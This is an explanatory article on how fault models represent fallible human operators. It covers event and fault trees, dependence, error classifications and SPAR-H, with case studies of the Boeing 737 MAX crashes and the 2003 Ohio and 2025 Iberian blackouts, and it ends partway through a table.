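# Modelling fallible human operators in the fault models of AI-assisted infrastructure

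## How fault models count human failure

A fault model describes which combinations of events can make a system fail and how likely they are. Engineers build such models for nuclear plants, power grids and chemical works, where the worst failures are too rare to estimate by counting past cases. These systems depend on operators, who supervise and control them in real time, usually in crews. A model that covers only pumps, valves and relays therefore leaves out a good part of the risk. The size of that part depends on what counts as human error. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quote a 1985 estimate of 50 to 70 percent for nuclear power plants.

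Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for including the operator in the model. An analyst identifies operator actions that could be missing, late or wrong, enters each one as a "human failure event", and estimates its human error probability (HEP), the chance that the action fails in the given situation. The field began with studies of aircraft weapons systems at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s, well before AI advisers were expected in control rooms. An AI adviser is an AI system that diagnoses, warns or recommends while the operator keeps the decision. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that process plant data together with signs of operator fatigue or overload, and offer guidance in real time.

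### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear engineers call this kind of modelling probabilistic risk assessment. As the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes it, the analyst picks the outcome to prevent, lists the initiating events that could lead to it, and estimates how often each happens. The analyst then works out which combinations of further failures lead to that outcome, multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each combination, and adds up the results.

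A small hypothetical plant has a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat and a pump that circulates cooling water. If the pump stops and the reaction continues, the vessel bursts. The pump stops about once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. An automatic trip should then shut down the reaction, but it fails 1 time in 100. If it fails, the operator has ten minutes to stop the reaction by hand, and fails 1 time in 20.

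An event tree shows this in chronological order. It starts at the initiating event and forks at each line of defence, with one branch for success and one for failure. Here it has three endings: the trip works and the plant is safe; the trip fails, but the operator acts and the plant is safe; or both fail and the vessel bursts. The frequency of the last ending is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years.

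A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes, and analysts use it to find the probabilities at the forks of an event tree. Suppose the trip consists of a temperature sensor, which reads falsely low 6 times in 1,000, and a controller, which freezes 4 times in 1,000. Either fault defeats the trip, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate and adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small. The trip therefore fails about 1 time in 100. If the plant had two sensors and either could set off the trip, both would have to fail to defeat it, so the analyst would join them with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities. A cut set is a set of failures sufficient to cause the outcome, such as "pump stops, sensor reads low, operator fails to act" in this plant.

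The operator's failure to act is the human failure event. Like the frozen controller, it is a basic event in the tree, which means the analyst does not break it down further. Human failure can enter elsewhere too. Kelly and Boring sort human actions by whether they come before the initiating event, help to cause it or respond to it. A technician who leaves the sensor out of calibration after a test makes an error months before the pump stops, while an operator who switches off the wrong pump causes the initiating event.

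*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) advises extending a fault tree down to component failures for which data are obtainable. This works better for valves, which fail in large numbers and leave maintenance records, than for a person responding to an accident that may never have happened before. Estimates for human failure then come from event databases, simulators and expert judgement, and are coarse. Kelly and Boring put ordinary human performance at one failure in 100 to one in 1,000, exceptionally good performance at one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and poor performance at one in ten or worse. They also mention that regulators are tempted to push the figures lower, which they call unrealistic. Analysts often start by entering a deliberately pessimistic probability of 0.5 and checking whether the tree's total changes. If it hardly changes, they do not need a better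 estimate.

### Dependence

Multiplying by 1 in 20 to get a figure of once in 20,000 years is right only if the operator fails just as often after the trip has failed as at any other time. But the sensor and controller that drive the trip may also feed the operator's screen. If they do, the screen shows a normal temperature when either one fails, and the operator's only sign of trouble is a low-flow alarm. If the operator then fails 1 time in 2, the frequency becomes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years. This is ten times the earlier frequency, with the same pump, trip and operator.

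Analysts call this change in one failure's probability after another failure "dependence". A margin of uncertainty around the original estimate would not have covered it. Analysts often express that margin as an "error factor", dividing the middle estimate by it to get a lower bound and multiplying to get an upper bound. With an error factor of 5, the operator's 1 in 20 becomes a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4, which still excludes 1 in 2.

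The NRC's *Tutorial on Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* uses a household example. A person sets an alarm clock wrong on 4 of 250 working days, the house loses power on 3, and the clock breaks once in 10,000 uses, so the alarm fails to ring with a probability of about 0.028. Adding a second plug-in clock reduces this to 0.012, nearly all of it from power cuts, which stop both clocks. The second figure assumes that the two settings are independent, although the tutorial includes a warning that setting one clock wrong affects the odds of setting the other wrong. If a person who set one clock wrong always set both wrong, the probability would return to about 0.028 and the second clock would add almost no protection.

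According to Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, even WASH-1400, the first reactor safety study, did not treat human failure events as independent. Analysts usually account for dependence by raising the probability of the later failure by judgement. THERP, an influential method from the early 1980s, has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. In one of Kelly and Boring's sample trees, operators must close two valves. The probability of failing to close the first is 0.01 and of failing to close the second is 0.5, a sensible figure for someone who has just missed the first. The probability of both failures is then 5 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for two independent failures at 0.01 each.

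### Kinds of human error

"Operator fails to act" can describe quite different kinds of error. The psychologist James Reason classified errors by how they relate to the person's intention, and the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces his 1990 definitions. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out or remember a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was good. Mistakes are failures in the judgement that produced the plan. In the small plant, an operator who reaches for the stop button and hits the one next to it has made a slip. An operator who means to stop the reaction but answers the telephone and forgets has had a lapse. An operator who decides that the low-flow alarm is false and deliberately leaves the reaction running has made a mistake.

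The remedies differ as well. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen to skilled people during familiar work, but that better design makes them rarer and less harmful. It recommends training based on good procedures to reduce mistakes. It classes deliberate departures from a rule separately, as violations, and considers most of them well-meant attempts to get the job done.

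Another classification is based only on the operator's action, not on the thinking behind it. An error of omission is a failure to do something required, and an error of commission is a wrong action that makes matters worse. Kelly and Boring pair lapses with omission and slips with commission, but a mistake can produce either, because an operator with the wrong picture of the plant may do nothing or may shut a healthy cooling line. Omissions are fairly easy to list in the trees, since every action the plant requires can have an entry for its absence. There is no such list for commissions, because an operator can do an unlimited number of wrong things, and the tree will contain only those that the analyst thought of.

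The odds of all these errors also depend on conditions that HRA calls performance shaping factors, such as stress, fatigue, skill, noise, the layout of the controls and, above all, the time available. Many methods start from a base probability and multiply it by a number for each factor. It helps to separate these factors from dependence, as Kelly and Boring do. Stress that makes every task somewhat more error-prone raises the individual probabilities but leaves the tasks as independent as before. If stress makes the whole crew defer to the shift supervisor, however, it creates dependence, because a single misjudgement can then spoil several actions.

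### Bounded rationality

HSE tells employers that human failure "is not random", and one of the better explanations of why comes from economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to replace the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one whose information and powers of calculation are limited. The older theory required things of a person that nobody in a control room with ten minutes to act has. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists them as knowledge of every available option, knowledge of what would follow from each, certainty about how to value the results, and a single scale on which to compare them.

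According to Simon, people instead search and "satisfice". They look through options one at a time and take the first that meets a rough standard. The standard rises as people find that good options are plentiful and falls as they find that good options are scarce. People also replace a large goal they cannot measure with a smaller one they can. Simon first noticed this in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two officials who agreed on the purpose of the city's playgrounds could not agree on how to spend the money. The public works administrator saw a playground as a physical facility to maintain, and the recreation administrator saw it as a place for supervised play.

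An operator who satisfices when diagnosing a fault will accept the first explanation that fits the alarms. This is sensible and usually right, because most faults are common ones. It goes wrong when an unusual fault looks like a familiar one, and the same mistake tends to recur across shifts. An operator whose working goal is to keep one reading inside its band is similarly prone to error when that reading stops reflecting the state of the vessel. So bounded rationality predicts errors that cluster in particular situations, whereas a fixed failure rate spreads them evenly over all situations.

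Suppose that in nine out of ten pump failures at the small plant, the screen shows the temperature climbing and the operator always copes. In the tenth, the screen looks normal and the operator fails half the time. An instructor who ran a representative mix of these cases in a simulator, with the trip disabled, would record a failure rate of 1 in 20, the same as in the event tree. Now suppose that the real trip fails only when the screen looks normal, and then 1 time in 10, which keeps its overall failure rate at 1 in 100. The screen is then misleading whenever the trip fails, and the operator's failure rate in those cases is 1 in 2. The 1 in 20 figure is correct for the same operator, but it averages over all pump failures, and in most of those the trip works and the operator isn't needed. A second operator looking at the same screen would not help much, because they would be likely to draw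 the same conclusion.

Bounded rationality has limits as a model of human operators. Simon's evidence came mainly from businesses and public administration, where people decide over weeks. His theory has little to offer on slips, such as pressing the wrong button by accident, because the operator did not choose that action as good enough. A failure rate adjusted for conditions may describe slips perfectly well. Bounded rationality also does not supply probabilities, and analysts can use it to make predictions only if they specify what the operator can see and is trying to achieve, and how much time there is.

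### Three ways to represent the operator

A designer can include an operator in a fault model in roughly three ways, and each gives a different result for the small plant.

The simplest approach is to treat the operator as a perfect fallback who notices the failed trip and stops the reaction every time. The frequency of a burst vessel is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0, so it disappears from the results. Few designers would defend this assumption as psychology, and it usually enters a safety case implicitly, through a line such as "the operator will intervene". HSE lists several forms of it among the common pitfalls of risk assessment: treating operators as superhuman, and assuming that somebody will always be present, detect the problem and act immediately.

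Treating the operator as a component with a failure rate gives the figure of 0.00005 a year. This number fits into the tree beside the hardware and lets the designer compare the benefit of a better alarm with that of a second sensor. Shaping factors and dependence levels can make the rate fit the situation better, provided that the analyst has seen which situations matter. HSE complains that some assessments give precise, usually very low, probabilities of human failure without stating any assumptions or sources.

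The designer can also model the operator as a decision-maker with goals and limits, and work out what such a person would do given what the screen shows. In the small plant, this leads the designer to the normal-looking temperature and so to the 0.0005. This approach can also reveal errors of commission that nobody had listed, because a wrong action may seem reasonable to the operator. It requires more assumptions, about beliefs and motives as well as frequencies, and these are harder to check than a count of failures. Vesely and colleagues caution that a decision based on a grossly wrong model will be grossly wrong too, and this applies to elaborate models of the operator as much as to crude ones. The designer can also combine the approaches by using a model of the decision-maker to supply the conditional probabilities for an ordinary tree.

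An AI adviser complicates all three representations. It may rely on the same faulty sensor as the automatic protection, in which case the operator is no longer a separate fallback. A failure rate from crews who worked without the adviser does not carry over to crews who may accept its output without checking it. A designer who models the operator as a decision-maker must also model the adviser, because its errors become part of what the operator believes about the plant.

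## The Boeing 737 MAX: assuming that pilots respond promptly

The best-documented fault model that treated the operator as a perfect fallback is Boeing's for the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months, killing everyone on board: Lion Air flight 610 off Java in October 2018, with 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Ejere in March 2019, with 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered unintended activation of this function before the aircraft entered service and had concluded that pilots would correct it promptly.

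### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to raise the nose further when it is already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The original version, described in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), activated only in manual flight, with the flaps retracted and a sensor showing a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, which move the same stabilizer. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

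On any given flight, MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Its original design allowed 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement per activation. After flight tests, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees at low speed, out of a physical maximum of 4.2 degrees nose-down. In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, calculated that two uncorrected activations would reach that maximum.

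### A rating that depended on the pilots

Aircraft makers begin a safety analysis with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list how each function could go wrong and rate the severity as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, meaning that it might reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. According to KNKT, a major failure may occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million. The rules required a fault tree only for hazardous and catastrophic failures, so Boeing did not build one for this hazard. The rating also did not require Boeing to use a second sensor.

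Boeing based the rating on what it expected pilots to do. It told the NTSB that it had assumed they would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and follow memorised procedures where needed. It used the same assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In an event tree, these assumptions are equivalent to giving the branch "crew fails to respond" a probability of zero. Making them at the rating stage did more damage than making them inside a tree would have done, because it removed the requirement to draw the tree.

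Whether the sensors failed too often depended on how the hazard was rated. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash, with two sensors on each aircraft, and put the failure rate at one in a million hours. That is well within the limit for a major hazard, but ten times the limit for a hazardous one. A rate based on one failure is weak evidence, but Boeing also had a longer record. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, it counted 25 false stall warnings on 737s during or shortly after take-off, mostly from angle-of-attack failures. This is about one in 10 million hours, which is the limit for a hazardous failure.

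### The three-second assumption

KNKT found that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that the crew would respond correctly within three seconds. The three-second figure appears in two places in the US requirements that KNKT reviewed. One rule requires an aircraft to remain controllable after its trim system has run at the normal rate for three seconds. Under guidance on autopilot failures, the pilot in a climb or cruise test waits at least three seconds after recognising the failure before starting to recover. Both are test conditions that set a minimum delay the aircraft has to tolerate. Boeing used the figure in its assessment as the longest an airline crew would take to respond in service.

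MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds. At that rate, the full 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds, which matches the first activations on the two accident flights, which lasted nine and ten seconds. A pilot who trims within three seconds therefore has to undo about a third as much movement as one who responds after the full movement.

Boeing tested its assumptions in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots felt the column grow heavy, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose dropping. According to the NTSB, Boeing wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The tests therefore left out the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor also produces.

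Accounts differ on how far the stabilizer moved in these tests. Boeing told the NTSB that it moved to the function's maximum authority. KNKT found that it stopped at the older limit of 0.6 degrees. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) quotes the Indonesian findings as giving three seconds of movement, or 0.81 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation, but judged it no worse than a single activation because they expected pilots to trim out each movement in turn.

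The missing alerts are an example of dependence, because the faulty sensor that starts the failure also clutters the information pilots need to diagnose it.

### What the crews faced

The captain's angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than the other sensor. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides also disagreed. MCAS began to act only after the crew retracted the flaps, when they were already working on other problems. The flight manuals did not mention MCAS. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors should have appeared, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

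The assumption held in one sense, because the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds. Pulling did not stop MCAS, however, because Boeing had disabled the cutout that normally interrupts nose-down trim when the pilot pulls, though only for MCAS. On the second activation, the captain took eight seconds to apply trim. MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes, and the captain countered it until he handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short. The force on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

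A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before, and landed safely. They too reacted on the column within two to three seconds, but KNKT found that they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to work out that they should switch off the electric trim with two cutout switches. That is over 70 times the assumed three seconds, which was a fair estimate only for the initial reaction.

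The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches after the second activation and apparently used them. This was the correct procedure, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The NTSB reports that about half a minute before impact the flight data were consistent with the switches being back on, and five seconds after two brief trim inputs MCAS pushed the nose down again. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had directed crews to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight.

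The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow attention and delay a response. Simulator studies have tried to measure this effect of stress.

### Training and maintenance

The Indonesian investigation partly supports the common argument that better pilots and mechanics would have prevented the crashes. KNKT lists nine contributing factors without ranking them. A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and investigators could not establish that the engineer who fitted it had tested it properly. The crew of the previous flight did not record the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning. On the accident flight, the first officer did not know the steps for unreliable airspeed that pilots are expected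 to memorise, and he took time to find the checklist. His training records showed similar difficulties. The captain handed over control without mentioning that the aircraft needed constant trimming.

The safe landing the evening before is the best evidence that the crew's performance mattered. But that captain had discussed the sensor replacement with an engineer before take-off, and had an extra pilot in the cockpit to help. Even so, the captain switched the trim off and then back on, and the problem returned.

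The reply rebuts the claim that Boeing's assumption was the only cause, but it does little to justify the assumption. A fault model for a worldwide fleet has to cover crews of varying skill and sensors that mechanics sometimes fit badly. If the outcome depends on how well the first officer trims the aircraft, the probability of crew failure is well above zero. KNKT also pointed out that test pilots, who usually have exceptional skill and know the aircraft better than most, had demonstrated compliance during certification.

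### Asking what the pilot believes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst starts instead by naming the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe: it is missing, it is given when it would cause harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. Finally, the analyst explains how each could happen. For a human controller, this means asking what the person would believe about the process, and which displays, training and experience would lead them to believe it.

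On the MAX, the pilots and MCAS both control the stabilizer. MCAS acts on one sensor reading, while the pilots act on what they see, hear and feel. The table applies the four questions to the pilots' trim controls, using what happened on the accident flights. The last column gives only plausible reasons, because nobody can know what the pilots thought.

| Unsafe action | On the MAX | Why it could seem reasonable |
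|---|---|---|
| Missing | The crew never use the cutout switches | A runaway stabilizer moves continuously, but this one stops when the pilot trims |
| Given when it does harm | The crew switch electric trim back on while the sensor still reads high | The column is too heavy to hold and electric trim would relieve it |
| Too late | The crew use the cutout switches when the aircraft is already far out of trim | The stick shaker and airspeed alerts point to a different checklist |
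| Stopped too soon | A pilot trims briefly, and MCAS starts again five seconds later | Nobody has told the pilot that the movement will return |

None of these entries requires a careless pilot. They also lead to a specific simulator test of how an airline crew responds to a false sensor reading when all the resulting alerts sound. The analyst can begin without a severity rating, so a "major" label would not have ended the inquiry.

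Such a table is much easier to fill in after two accidents, but some of the information was available earlier. Boeing staff had discussed repeated activation, and the 25 false stall warnings were on record. A more lasting limitation is that STPA does not supply probabilities. With it, Boeing would have known what to examine, but not how often crews would fail.

### Credit for an alarm response

Chemical companies use a cruder method, layer-of-protection analysis, to avoid relying too heavily on operators. An engineer multiplies probabilities as in an event tree, but uses round numbers and counts only independent safeguards. The engineer usually assumes that an operator's response to an alarm will fail 1 time in 10. Even this much reliability may be assumed only if the alarm is independent of the initiating fault, the required action is clear and practised, and the operator has enough time,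 commonly at least ten minutes.

If Boeing had applied the same figure, with crews failing 1 time in 10 and sensors failing between once in 10 million and once in a million flight hours, it would have calculated that the aircraft would be lost between once in 100 million and once in 10 million flight hours. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is once in a billion flight hours, so the design would have missed it by a factor of 10 to 100. But the crew would not have qualified for the credit, because no alert identified the fault, the alerts that did sound came from the same bad sensor, and the pilots had minutes at best. Of the three crews whose flights the NTSB examined, two lost the aircraft.

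Like the three seconds, the figure of 0.1 is a convention, not a measurement of a particular crew. It is too optimistic for an operator facing a flood of alarms and probably too pessimistic for one with an hour and a single clear signal. Its advantage is that a designer who needs to reduce risk a thousandfold cannot rely on the operator alone and has to add hardware.

### What US rules now require

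The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its majority staff's findings in September 2020. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers", along with a lack of openness by Boeing's management and poor FAA oversight. Business Jet Traveler reported that the faulty assumptions included pilot response times. That December Congress passed a law that barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the maker has used realistic pilot response times, backed by test data or other technical validation. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Pilot Training Requirements*, current to April 2026, this ban starts only after the FAA issues certain other regulations.

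The FAA revised its rule on system safety assessments in August 2024. Under the accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, a manufacturer that relies on crew action has to verify that the aircraft provides the necessary indications, and that pilots will recognise them and can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. It also has to consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all, and must not use crew action as a substitute for sound design. When the situation is complex, specialists may need to confirm their judgement in a simulator. Manufacturers have been working on methods for this. Their trade association, GAMA, published a procedure for predicting crew errors in December 2024, which is listed on its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page.

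The guidance still leaves the probability of crew error out of the safety calculation. The FAA states that estimates of this probability are "not currently considered feasible", although nuclear analysts have made such estimates for decades. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may treat the crew's action as successful, which gives it a failure probability of zero. Otherwise the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

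## Grid operators in a cascading blackout

Researchers who model power grids have attempted the kind of estimate that the FAA considers infeasible. They are most concerned with cascades, in which a transmission line trips (disconnects automatically) and its power shifts to other lines, some of which may then overload and trip too. Operators can stop a cascade early on by adjusting power stations' output or by shedding load, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied. They had an hour to do this in Ohio in 2003 after the first important line failed, but only about half a minute in Spain in 2025 after the first generators disconnected.

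### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began on the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control room operators had not noticed that their alarms had failed. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event, and FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. The rest of the computer system generally kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring organisations. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the same readings by paging through many separate screens, but they had no reason to, because an empty alarm list normally means that nothing is wrong. Taking a lack of alarms as evidence that all is well is a form of automation bias,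 the tendency to rely on an automated aid without checking.

The computer staff knew more than the operators did. The server that ran the alarms failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54, and they were paged automatically each time. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server and seen its programs running, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked.

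Over the next 35 minutes FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines. The first tripped at 15:05 while carrying 44 percent of its rated load, the second at 15:32 at 88 percent, and the third at 15:41 at 93 percent of its emergency rating. All three had touched trees that had grown too tall.

The control room did receive news of the trouble by telephone. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called about a brief trip on a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operator had seen no sign of it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at its own substation, and the operator answered that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. A minute later AEP dismissed its own equipment's record as a fluke. From about 15:35 power stations and another FirstEnergy control centre reported voltage spikes and other disturbances, and the operators concluded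 that something was wrong, but that it was probably "somebody else's problem". They were satisficing, in Simon's sense, because they accepted the first explanation that fitted both the calls and the lack of alarms, which was a fault on another company's network. They also rarely shared what they knew with each other. One worked across the hall from the others, and each kept a separate handwritten log.

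At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability body, holds the operators partly responsible for not reporting the problem sooner, since they had received no new alarm for about an hour and a half.

MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability across the region, should have been FirstEnergy's second safeguard. It ran software that estimates the state of the grid and predicts which lines would overload if another one failed. While correcting an error in the software around midday, a MISO analyst switched off the trigger that ran it every five minutes, forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. This memory failure is a lapse in Reason's classification. After MISO discovered the mistake, missing data about another line kept the software from working properly until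 16:04. The two safeguards failed for unrelated reasons, but each failure made the other more serious, because MISO could not give FirstEnergy's operators the warning they needed.

A fourth 345-kilovolt line tripped at 16:05:57, and the cascade spread across the Northeast within minutes. The Task Force calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts (MW) of load around Cleveland and Akron before that moment could have averted the blackout. This was about an eighth of what FirstEnergy's customers were using. The operators had 24 minutes to do it after the 15:42 call. By 15:45 the shift supervisor was telling a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but the operators shed no load and never declared an emergency.

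It isn't clear that a better crew would have shed enough load in those 24 minutes. FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers by remote control, its operators had never practised for a major disturbance, and the load they needed to shed grew with each further line that failed. The operators had a better opportunity earlier, when they had more time but didn't know they needed to act.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

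The Iberian blackout of April 2025 was the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years and the first there to result from a cascade of excess voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, had 49 experts investigate it, and in March 2026 they attributed it to many interacting factors (*28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work but that equipment must supply or absorb in the right amounts. A surplus raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines add to the surplus, and operators can connect devices called shunt reactors to absorb it.

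In the half hour before the collapse, power on the Iberian grid twice began to swing back and forth, first from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that control-room operators responded manually by cutting Spain's exports to France, connecting more lines within southern Spain, and changing the operating mode of the direct-current link to France. These measures damped the swings but also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors to raise the voltage when it dipped during the swings. ENTSO-E's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), show that about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest manually and did not have time.

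At 12:32:57 generators in Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW off the grid. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. These losses also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected to protect themselves. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada disconnection, Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29. The panel's classification of the incident, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), shows that voltage in Spain exceeded 110 percent of nominal for only 16 seconds, short of the 30-second threshold for a voltage violation. Automatic load shedding, which might have prevented the Ohio blackout, started but could not stop a collapse driven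 by excess voltage.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), maintains that the panel's report clears it, citing the finding that all the analyses for that day showed the system meeting its security criteria. The panel listed the manual operation of the reactors among the causes but explicitly avoided assigning liability. These positions are compatible, because operators can follow their protocol, keep the voltage within its permitted range, and still leave the grid with less margin than it turns out to need.

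This case is hard to represent in a fault model. In the last 24 seconds, the probability that an operator would fail to reconnect the reactors was practically 1. An analyst who entered this as a human failure event would be attributing to the operator a failure caused by the design decision to use manual switches. The operators influenced the outcome earlier, through actions that were correct for the problem they could see but made a different problem worse. Those actions are not quite errors of commission, and a fault tree that includes only omitted actions would leave them out.

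### Multiplying a base rate

Several grid researchers have estimated the probability of operator error during a cascade with SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), a method from nuclear engineering. In *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, the analyst first separates failures of diagnosis from failures of action. The nominal human error probability is 0.01 for working out what is going on and 0.001 for an action such as pressing a button or turning a dial. If a task involves both, the analyst adds the two results.

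The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier that is applied to the probability of error. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, explain that most factors have levels for nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and some also have levels for better-than-nominal conditions. Extreme stress multiplies the probability by 5 and high stress by 2. Having barely enough time multiplies it by 10, while extra time multiplies it by 0.1. If there is too little time to do the task, the analyst sets the probability to 1.

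FirstEnergy's control room after 14:14 is a simple case. Missing or misleading displays multiply the base diagnosis error probability of 0.01 by 50, which gives 0.5 even for an operator who is unstressed and otherwise well informed. The displays are easy to rate this way in hindsight, but an analyst working in July 2003 would have had to think of an alarm system that failed silently.

Straight multiplication can give probabilities above 1. A diagnosis with minimum time, extreme stress and a highly complex situation comes to 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 2.5. The method's manual, NUREG/CR-6883, therefore has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors. If N is the nominal probability and M the product of the multipliers, then

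HEP = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1).

This brings the 2.5 down to 0.72. The correction also makes the method uneven at three adverse factors, where it starts to apply. Minimum time and extreme stress alone give an uncorrected 0.5. If the analyst also rates the situation moderately complex, which has a multiplier of 2, the correction applies and the estimate rises only to 0.503, even though the situation is twice as bad by the method's own scale.

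### Putting the error into a chain of line failures

*Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures* (Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) combines SPAR-H with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next step depends only on the present state. The paper cites as motivation the 2003 blackout and the 2011 blackout in the American Southwest, in which about 7 million people lost power after an 11-minute disturbance. During those 11 minutes, the regional coordinator issued no instructions and the transmission operators took only limited action.

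A state in their model consists of the number of failed lines, the operators' "response level", and whether the cascade has ended. At each step, either the cascade stops for good or exactly one more line fails, and no line returns to service. The researchers applied the model to the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test network with 186 lines. They had no public data on the lines' capacities, so they estimated each capacity from normal power flows and assigned it to one of five sizes from 20 to 800 MW.

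The basic stopping probability comes from simulations in which operators always respond correctly. Wang and colleagues multiply it by a factor g to account for error:

g = 1 − b × HEP.

Here b sets how much an error matters at that stage. When g is 1, operator error has no effect, and when g is 0, the cascade cannot stop. The response level determines both b and the HEP. The researchers used only two of the eight factors, time and stress, to keep the model manageable. The table gives the results for both nominal probabilities.

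| Level | State of the grid | Time and stress | b | Diagnosis: HEP, g | Action: HEP, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 lines failed, none above 80 MW | Extra time (× 0.1), nominal stress (× 1) | 10 | 0.001, 0.99 | 0.0001, 0.999 |
| 2 | 6 to 10 lines failed, or the largest is between 80 and 500 MW | Nominal time (× 1), high stress (× 2) | 2.5 | 0.02, 0.95 | 0.002, 0.995 |
| 3 | 11 to 50 lines failed, or one of at least 500 MW | Minimum time (× 10), extreme stress (× 5) | 1.5 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.925 |
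| 4 | More than 50 lines failed | Inadequate time (certain failure) | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

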